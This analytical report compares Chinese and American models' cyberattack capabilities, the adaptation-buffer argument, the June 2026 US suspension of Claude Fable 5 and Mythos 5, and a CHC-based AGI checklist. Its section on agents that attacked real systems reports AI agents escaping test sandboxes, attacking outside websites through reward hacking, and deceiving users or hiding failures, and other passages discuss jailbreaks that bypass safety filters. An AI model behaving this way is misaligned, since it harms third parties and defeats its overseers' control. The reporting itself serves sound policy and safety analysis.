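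In the same month, Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to lead Arena's coding leaderboard, NDTV reported. That ranking was a very poor guide to which model was most dangerous. Capability tests within cybersecurity were more consistent, with the leading American models ahead of Kimi K3 on both tests and Kimi K3 ahead of GLM-5.2.

The Decoder suggests that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at attacks than at ordinary coding. Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for cyberattacks, so a model trained on those outputs would have had few examples of such work in its training data. If this is right, filters on American services limit what imitators can learn as well as what customers can do. But the evidence is circumstantial, and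 the results would look the same if Moonshot had put less effort into training for exploits.

### Testing with the outer safeguards off

In both evaluations, the institutes measured the capabilities of American closed models without the filters used in the public service, because they wanted to know the most each model could do. The refusals trained into the models stayed in place. When CAISI compared safeguards in its GLM-5.2 evaluation, it turned the filters back on.

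The American models' result of 20 out of 41 therefore describes what they can do, and someone with an ordinary account could probably get less from them. This difference disappears for Kimi K3 once its weights are public, because anyone who downloads it decides which filters to add, if any.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a model would succeed at a fraction c of an attacker's tasks, and that the safeguards around it block a fraction b of the attempts. The attacker then succeeds at c(1 − b) of them. If the ExploitBench scores stand in for c, an American closed model gives an attacker less help than an unprotected Kimi K3 when

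0.76 × (1 − b) < 0.32, or b > 0.58.

Its safeguards would have to stop at least 58% of attempts. For completing "The Last Ones", where the best American models succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts and Kimi K3 in one, they would have to stop about 85%. For code execution, they would have to stop every attempt, because Kimi K3 never managed it. These figures are crude, since an ExploitBench score includes partial progress and determined attackers adapt. But they show that weak safeguards can make a less capable model the more dangerous one for some tasks, but only tasks it can do.

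Hackers have already found models behind the frontier useful. Luz Ding and Mark Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. This doesn't show that hackers use American models any less.

### A three-month delay on "The Last Ones"

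Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones". UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in three of ten attempts in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The first Chinese model to complete it was Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April.

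The evaluators reached almost the same conclusion about both models. If someone gives either model access to a network and tells it to attack, it can take over a small, poorly defended company system without human help. Trailing the United States delayed this dangerous ability by about three months.

The delay was longer when measured by average progress. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, Claude Opus 4.6 reached step 16 and Mythos Preview reached step 22. Kimi K3 was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released five months earlier, in February.

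First completions also depend on luck. A model that succeeds on average once in every 20 attempts has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Kimi K3's true success rate could be well below 10%, and the difference between its one success and Mythos Preview's three could easily be due to chance. The difference between one success and the six or seven that the best American models achieved in July is much harder to explain by chance.

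An attacker can make up for low reliability by trying again. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 22 independent attempts give a 90% chance that at least one will work. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a full run costs $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. But in a real company, failed attempts might alert the security staff. "The Last Ones" has no active defenders or defensive software, and it doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms. Its designers also made sure there was a route through the network. The results are good evidence about weakly defended networks, but they can't show whether either model could break into a well-defended one.

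### The adaptation buffer

In her April 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls this kind of delay an "adaptation buffer", the time between when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and when it becomes widely available. Defenders can use this time to prepare.

Toner observes that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any given level of performance falls quickly. A policy aimed at the frontier can focus on the few organisations with enormous computing clusters. But preventing anyone from obtaining a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, means regulating more and more people as the necessary hardware gets cheaper. She argues that trying to do this indefinitely would be ineffective and a threat to freedom, and that policymakers should instead assume the capability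 will spread and prepare for it.

The buffer is the time between when people can foresee a capability and when it spreads, and it is long enough only if the necessary defences take less time than that. For the ability to complete "The Last Ones", one could count from the announcement of Mythos Preview to 27 July, the date by which Moonshot had planned to publish Kimi K3's weights. This gives 111 days, or about 16 weeks. (Moonshot did later release the weights, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms.) In 16 weeks, a company could install security updates and turn on proper logging, both of which UK AISI recommends. Rebuilding the security of a hospital network or an electricity supplier in that time would be much harder.

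Governments and developers can lengthen the buffer at either end. Better forecasting moves t₀ earlier, and Toner praises companies for running trials of how much their models help people make biological weapons. Delaying open release moves t₁ later. Toner supports limited measures to delay it and values the existing practice of keeping frontier models private while open equivalents follow months or years later.

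The best argument for treating the American lead as a safety measure is that Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, so anything that slows them down also tends to delay the moment when anyone can download a model with dangerous capabilities. If American companies keep their own models closed in the meantime, defenders gain time.

The argument requires defenders to have access to the closed models, or at least to know what those models can do. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to selected organisations for defensive work. A small company that wasn't selected gets a warning but can't use the model. Toner's suggestions don't rely on AI defending against AI. They include training the operators of critical infrastructure, planning for recovery after large attacks, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment.

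Toner also lists several ways the strategy could fail. AI might advance so quickly that several new threats arrive at once, or infrastructure operators might not change their practices in time. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, in which case a lag measured at a model's release would overstate the time available. UK AISI says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

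The strategy covers only misuse by people. Toner is less confident that societies could adapt in the same way to AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience of machines more capable than themselves.

### Country and open release

CAISI's evaluations can't show whether the weaknesses of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 come from being Chinese or from being open-weight, because CAISI compared Chinese open-weight models with American closed ones. To separate the two effects, CAISI would also need results for American open-weight models and Chinese closed ones on the same tests.

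There is little evidence of either kind. In 2025, CAISI tested several DeepSeek models alongside American ones, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents based on it were also 12 times as likely to follow a hijacker's instructions as agents based on frontier American models. But NIST's summary doesn't give separate results for gpt-oss, which would have been the most useful comparison.

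There appears to be no comparable public test of Chinese closed models. One good candidate would be the latest version of Alibaba's flagship Qwen model, whose weights the company has not released. Another would be GLM-5.2 as Zhipu serves it to its own customers. Comparing that service with the downloaded weights would show how much protection Zhipu adds, since the model and the country would be the same.

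Robustness varies considerably among Chinese models, which suggests that nationality explains only part of the difference. GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack less than a year after CAISI had found DeepSeek's agents easy to hijack, and it refused most openly malicious requests even with a jailbreak. The two evaluations used different sets of attacks, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. But CAISI found GLM-5.2 more robust than other recent Chinese open-weight models in the same round of tests.

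Some risks come from open release itself, whichever country the model comes from. UK AISI calls the risk of misuse from publishing a dangerous model's weights "persistent and irreversible", but also lists benefits of open release, including privacy, lower costs and safety research that needs access to the weights. According to The Decoder, the AI hosting company Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July.

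The House Homeland Security Committee (November 2026) found that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary tests may miss. It also found that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight alternative and recommended building one. Such a model could reduce dependence on Chinese developers and the risk of hidden behaviour that serves Beijing, but it would not prevent misuse by criminals, who could download the American weights just as easily. If it were better at cyberattacks than the Chinese models it replaced, it would make misuse worse and shorten the adaptation buffer.

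### Agents that attacked real systems

The most serious known accidents of 2026 involved American models. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a secure test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic also reported incidents over the summer in which its models got past security controls and attacked outside websites. Meta reported a similar breach, according to Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*.

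Kimi K3 also escaped from a test environment that UK AISI had developed and reached information outside it. Ding and Anderson report that, unlike the models in some of the American incidents, it did not try to break into other companies' websites. Frontier Security, the research firm that disclosed the escape, worried more about who could use the model, because Kimi K3 is publicly available and an attacker could use the same ability.

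Nobody had asked the American agents to attack outside systems, so these incidents differ from the misuse that refusal tests measure. A model might refuse every malicious request and still cause harm while pursuing an ordinary goal. Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, attributes much of the problem to reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well on a task. OpenAI identified this as a main cause of the attack on Hugging Face. Colville finds the same basic problem in American and Chinese models, and cites a paper in which Alibaba's Qwen team considers it inevitable when developers train a system hard towards an imperfect goal.

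The American incidents support the view that greater capability can raise expected harm, since a weaker agent might never have escaped. But they are poor evidence about which country's models are safer, because American companies may have tested more capable agents in more demanding conditions, and they disclosed the incidents. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, notes that Chinese law requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. The United States has no comprehensive federal requirement for public disclosure either, but OpenAI and Anthropic published details.

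Technical papers from Chinese developers describe milder events. In some, agents used network access that their test environments already allowed, and in others they crashed internal systems. None of the papers Colville reviewed describes an attack on an outside party, which could mean that none took place or that no company has reported one. A Reuters article in The Straits Times, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, adds that at least 20 studies and evaluations have found agents running on Chinese models deceiving users, hiding failures or trying to get round restrictions. But Reuters found no evidence that these agents had escaped their operators' control, as American ones had.

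### Safety work by Chinese developers

Chinese companies publish little about their safety tests. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6% (The Indian Express, *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*). Developers had published results by the time of launch for only nine of the models.

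SemiAnalysis gave no equivalent figure for American companies, so the percentage does not support a comparison with them. It also counts every release since 2021, giving an old or minor model the same weight as a new flagship. A more telling finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model along with public tests for all three main dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The companies may have run such tests privately.

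The Chinese government recognises these dangers in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists models that acquire resources without permission, deceive their evaluators or hide what they can do. But according to SemiAnalysis, the framework creates no mandatory duties tied to a model's capability, and China's binding rules mainly cover AI applications and their effects on users.

Developers became more cautious in the second half of 2026. In August, Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Zhipu also warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before publishing the weights.

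The delay doesn't seem to have produced strong safeguards. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 refused none of its offensive tasks and completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had seen from an openly available model. Anthropic reported that relatively simple techniques could bypass the safeguards. In its tests, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic has a commercial interest in such findings and campaigns for tighter chip controls, but NIST also judged GLM-5.3 only about four months behind the leading American systems.

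Other companies have tried to limit what their models can do. Tencent reduced the offensive cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. This suits open-weight models better than training them to refuse, because users can remove a refusal fairly easily but would have to teach the model a missing skill themselves. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that leaving offensive material out of the training data was a good compromise between cost and effectiveness, though no method could remove the risk entirely.

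As more developers choose to limit their models' cyber capabilities, a low score on a cyber benchmark will become harder to interpret. It could mean that a company was unable to build a better attacker or chose not to. An evaluator who counted every low score as evidence of a Chinese lag would mistake some safety measures for weakness.

Beijing may also restrict open release. In October, China's commerce ministry proposed an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The draft could also limit the use abroad of language models that officials consider "world-leading". Charles Li of TeamT5, a firm that tracks cyber activity in the region, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards these capabilities as strategic assets. If the rules keep the most capable Chinese models from being published, they could lengthen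 the adaptation buffer even if the American lead shrinks.

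## The US order that suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government limited foreign use of two American AI models four months before the Chinese government proposed such limits on China's best models. Anthropic had released the two American models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public, with filters meant to block dangerous cybersecurity work. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions, to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, the programme through which it had been sharing Mythos Preview with defenders since April.

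Three days after the release, the US government barred foreigners from using either model, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The order rested on the assumptions that a model's capability makes it dangerous and that a user's nationality is a workable guide to who will misuse it.

### From the letter to the restoration

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick required a licence before any "foreign person", inside or outside the United States, could use the models, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, it disabled both models for all customers that night. Its older models,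 such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Lutnick gave no reason in the letter. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an unnamed official said that another company had found a way around the safeguards. That company was Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. The official added that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks describing the flaw as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon".

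Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account, describing the flaw as narrow and saying it had exposed only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The company said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It warned that recalling models over flaws of this size as a general rule would halt almost all new releases.

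On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time. Four days later the government lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July Fable 5 returned worldwide with an additional filter. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards. Lutnick explained publicly that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

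### The legal basis

Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets his department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lawyers call such a notice an "is informed" letter. The department had often sent them to stop exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.

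Applying these powers to an online AI model was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions from 2009 to 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never obtains the weights. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the Commerce Department did not already have that power.

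The government could reply that access is equivalent to export because a rival can copy a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write readable source code, but computers run object code, which people mostly can't read. A skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States excludes object code. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make object code an export under that rule, the possibility of distillation is a weak reason to treat model access as one.

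Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, finds the government's position more plausible. A model's answer might itself count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary for developing or using tools for cyberattacks. But this argument covers only dangerous answers, so to justify blocking all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers, which was in dispute.

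The department did not seek the formal agreement of other agencies. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export control bureau, told a House committee in July that "is informed" letters don't require it (S&P Global, 2026). Two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress had already sent a letter asking what evidence Lutnick had used and whether the department had tested other models to the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). On 23 June, a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, a week before the government lifted it.

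### Did Fable 5's capability create the hazard?

The danger of a jailbreak depends on what attackers can do without it. Let j be what an attacker could do with Fable 5 after getting round its safeguards, and o what the same attacker could do with the best alternative. Withdrawing Fable 5 then reduces the attacker's ability by

max(0, j − o).

If other models are just as useful for the task, withdrawing this one achieves nothing, however capable it is.

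Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. The Kimi result is particularly awkward for the government because an American order to an American company couldn't stop foreigners from using a Chinese model.

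Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in this result. The tests also cover only what Amazon had already found. The best argument for the order is that the same weakness might have unlocked more. A hole in Fable 5's filters could expose the model that Anthropic itself considers better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws, so it could do more harm than a hole in GPT-5.5's. The law firm Mishcon de Reya observes that Anthropic had described these dangers in detail before the release and played down the flaw afterwards. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer's analysis from Centre Law Group, finds the government's case persuasive because it is safer to stop access first and settle the technical questions later.

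That reasoning supports a pause of a few days while engineers investigate, but it becomes less convincing as the investigation proceeds. The eventual remedy also suggests that the flaw was small. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous requests and answers, and sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets a user into this margin, while a serious one reaches the harmful abilities beyond it. Anthropic believes Amazon's technique stayed within the margin.

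The new classifier stops the technique in more than 99% of cases and sends the blocked request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 can find the same vulnerabilities, so the change can have done little to reduce what an attacker could learn from the requests in Amazon's report, although it might stop variations that would have obtained more information from Fable 5. The classifier also interrupts legitimate programming more often. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that after the model's return, some users complained of tighter limits on coding and refusals to answer basic biology questions.

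Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risk, and that such assessments were CAISI's job. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That account makes it harder to see why Fable 5 needed a worldwide restriction when weaker models with weaker safeguards did not, although even strong safeguards can have a gap.

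The government treated models with similar capabilities differently. Rozenshtein reports that it had no plans to place export controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. The order also did not cover the earlier Mythos Preview, which had succeeded in UK AISI's simulated network attack. The security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco confirmed that they still had access to it, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. There was a good reason to let them keep it, since both were vetted organisations using the model for defence, but this means the government's decision depended on who had access as well as on what the model could do.

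Two weeks later, the government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners. This made its treatment of the two companies more consistent, but OpenAI received a request before release, while Anthropic received an order three days after release.

### Nationality as a proxy for misuse

Nationality is a plausible proxy for some threats. Foreign intelligence services have the skill and motive to exploit a powerful hacking model, and American police can't easily arrest people abroad. Screening users by nationality is imprecise, but it might be worthwhile if a single successful attack could cause enormous harm.

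But the order was much broader than the threat Lutnick cited. It covered the whole world, while Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries. American export law treats anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident as foreign. Under the order, a Russian citizen with permanent residence in the United States could have used Fable 5, but a British official defending a hospital network could not.

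Nationality would be a poor filter even if foreign users posed a greater risk than American ones. Suppose that one American user in a million is planning a serious attack, and that foreign users are ten times as likely to be doing so. Excluding all foreigners would then cut off 99,999 harmless people for every attacker. American attackers would keep their access. So would any foreign attacker who could get an American account, and people willing to break a model's safeguards are likely to lie about their nationality to get one.

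The order's treatment of Anthropic's staff was its least sensible part. Rozenshtein points out that a ban on foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government. Employees with access to the weights can do far more damage than a customer, so there is a case for vetting them. But a citizenship test is a poor substitute for checking each person's background and limiting what they can copy.

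Nationality was also impractical to check. Customers connect to Claude through their own software, and one company's account may serve staff and contractors in many countries. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that, under the order, a business would have had to trace every tool or automated agent that could pass a foreigner's request to the model. Some American multinationals restricted access by location instead. JPMorgan Chase cut off access for its staff in Hong Kong, according to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*. Location is easier to check than citizenship, but it is an even weaker indicator of a person's intentions.

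The government soon moved away from using nationality as the test for access. Lutnick's second letter allowed foreign employees of approved organisations, and Anthropic's own foreign staff, to use Mythos 5. Access now depended on whether an organisation was trustworthy, which is much closer to the real question. All of the approved organisations were American at that stage.

### How laws define the most capable models

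The June order named two models but did not define the capability that made them dangerous. The main AI laws instead set general criteria, though they differ in what they measure.

| Rule | Which models or services it covers | Type of criterion | Does the developer's country matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" models | Capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, presumed above 10²⁵ operations of training compute | Relative definition, absolute presumption | No, if the model is on the EU market |
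| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations of training compute, with extra duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Absolute | No |
| China's 2023 generative AI measures | Services offered to the public in mainland China, with a security assessment for those able to sway opinion or mobilise people | No capability threshold | No, the location of the service's users matters |
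| US order of June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None given | Yes in practice, and so did the user's nationality |

An absolute threshold stays the same as models improve. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each of a model's parameters and each token of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters would pass the EU's threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, since

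6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁵.

A model would need ten times as much training compute to pass California's threshold. Developers know how much compute they are using during training, so they can tell in advance which rules will apply. But compute is only a rough guide to danger, because better methods and distillation reduce the compute a given ability requires. A model below both thresholds could be very good at finding flaws in software.

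The EU's underlying definition compares a model with the most advanced ones, so the threshold rises as they improve. The definition covers an efficient model that matches the leaders with little compute but, read literally, stops covering a model once better ones appear. The fixed presumption partly makes up for this, and the European Commission can also designate models on other grounds.

None of the three laws would treat equally capable models differently based on their developers' countries. China's proposed export ban would, because it covers technology leaving China, and its "world-leading" category also depends on how a technology compares with others. The EU law grants the power closest to the one Lutnick used, since the Commission can require a developer to withdraw a risky model, but only from the European market.

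The United States briefly had a more general rule, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which put the weights of some advanced models on the export control list. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could publish the technical features that concern it, so that developers know the limit in advance.

### What allies lost

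The US government alone made a leading model unavailable worldwide within hours, without touching any computers abroad. This was possible because Anthropic kept the weights on servers it controlled and had to obey American law. The government cannot withdraw open-weight models this way once people have downloaded them.

Britain asked for an exemption, but The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the White House told Downing Street there was "zero chance". An American official said that exempting any country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical", according to Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026), a repost of a New York Post article. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* quotes Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, as saying that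 everyone in Britain had been cut off from the most advanced AI in the world. People in America had also lost access, but only the US government could restore it.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had just secured a place in Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). It lost that place less than two weeks later. The European Commission then negotiated with the White House, because Anthropic could no longer decide who used its product. *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who accepted that the new models raised serious security concerns but objected to measures that discriminated against partners.

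If the order was meant to give defenders more time, excluding allies had serious drawbacks. The official who spoke to Axios wanted the model locked down while the American government strengthened its security, which is the reasoning behind an adaptation buffer. But European hospitals and banks also need that time, and many run the same software as American ones. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that excluding foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis.

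The practical loss was smaller than some reactions implied. The Next Web reported that British hospitals, financial firms and researchers had built Fable 5 into their work, but the model had been available for only three days. They could go back to Opus 4.8 or use GPT-5.5, so they lost only the difference between Fable 5 and the next best model. But these obvious substitutes were also American, and the US government could withdraw them in the same way. The order showed that allies had no protection against losing every American model, which would have been far worse.

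Other options were limited. Britain had no frontier model of its own. French politicians called for more support for Mistral, which The Next Web describes as the EU's only serious contender. But Europe lacks large data centres and the power to run them, according to The Decoder. Chinese open-weight models would have freed users from an American veto, but they were weaker and had other problems. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong, but countries would be at fault if they failed to diversify, according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026).

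Allies may also lose access because a company chooses to withhold it. In September, Anthropic reportedly declined to give Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute, although it had given the model to similar American bodies. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says British officials saw this as part of a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

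The episode is good evidence that a country with a lead in AI capability has power over those who depend on its models, but weak evidence that this power lasts. Each time Washington uses it, other countries have more reason to pay for a substitute, even an inferior one. The power was also most effective at home, where Anthropic added a filter and promised closer cooperation. No ally is known to have made a concession. Kessler told Congress that other developers now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" if they did not submit their models voluntarily.

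### What the shutdown cost the United States

The order targeted foreigners, but much of the immediate harm fell on Americans. American businesses and security teams lost access to the models along with everyone else. Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public a few weeks earlier, at a valuation of more than $900 billion, and DW described the order as a potentially major setback to those plans. The suspension was probably too short to do lasting commercial damage by itself.

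The damage to trust is harder to measure and may last longer. Foreign customers choosing a supplier must now consider that Washington could interrupt the service without notice. American developers can't be sure what standard the government will apply to them. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, Neil Chilson, a former acting chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, warned that companies would compete for political favours instead of building better products. There were grounds to suspect favouritism, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and was already in court with the company over that decision, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the export order.

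A permanent rule of this kind could also harm American research. Rozenshtein argues that it would make it very hard for frontier developers to hire the foreign researchers they rely on. The AI critic Gary Marcus warned that it could send some Chinese-born researchers back to China, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. If they joined Chinese developers, their expertise would help close the American lead that the rule is meant to protect.

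## Scoring closeness to AGI with a checklist of human abilities

Anyone who says that the leading models are close to AGI needs a definition of AGI and a way to measure how far the models are from meeting it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers the most detailed proposal for both. It scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, with 100% meaning AGI. Its 33 authors include Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the AI critic Gary Marcus, so the definition isn't the work of a single camp.

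These scores show which abilities were missing, but they don't support the conclusion that AI was more than halfway to AGI by August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.

### Ten domains from intelligence testing

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They compare the AI with a single person, not with the combined knowledge of every expert, and they leave out physical skills.

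The checklist is based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities. For over a century, psychologists have given people large sets of mental tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people do well. If people who are good at remembering word lists also tend to be good at remembering stories, but are no better than others at rotating shapes in their heads, the two memory tests probably draw on a shared ability. This method, called factor analysis, produced a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow the theory.

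Kevin McGrew, a psychologist and one of the definition's 33 authors, had earlier listed 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the definition drops six physical or sensory abilities and derives its ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth ten points.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Points GPT-5 still lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
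| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 27 | 57 | 43 |

The zero for long-term memory storage is the most important result. The tests in this domain include tasks that are easy for people, such as recalling a shopping list from earlier in the day or the plot of a film seen last weekend. Neither model could retain what it learned from one session to the next. Both did better at retrieving what they had learned in training, but they lost all four points for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. In reasoning, GPT-5 lost two of the four points for working out a hidden rule from examples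 and the single point for adapting to a rule from feedback on its guesses.

Graders score models by hand. The definition describes tasks and gives examples rather than a fixed set of questions, so a developer can't simply train a model on the answers. But two graders may reach different totals for the same model.

The scores are also old for this field. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models would probably gain some points, at least on reasoning, but someone would have to grade the whole list again to get a proper total. Both models are OpenAI's, so the scores can't be used to compare Chinese and American models.

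### A score of 90% without memory

The total is a plain average of the ten domains. If a system had full marks in nine domains and stored no long-term memories at all, its score would be

(9 × 100% + 0%) / 10 = 90%.

Such a system would forget every customer, colleague and mistake at the end of each session. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example themselves and call it a form of "amnesia". They warn that the total score can mislead and recommend publishing the full profile with it. They also don't count 90% as AGI, since their definition requires 100%.

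An average lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, doesn't allow this when one of the scores is zero:

(100 × 100 × … × 100 × 0)^(1/10) = 0.

The same system therefore scores 90% by one method and nothing by the other.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise. For domain scores s₁ to s₁₀, the generalised mean is

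M(p) = ((s₁^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p).

When p is 1, M(p) is the plain average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it becomes the harmonic mean, which weak domains pull down even further. Fourati averages M(p) over all p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (a point above the published total) to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. By the same calculation, the system with nine perfect domains and no memory would score about 38%.

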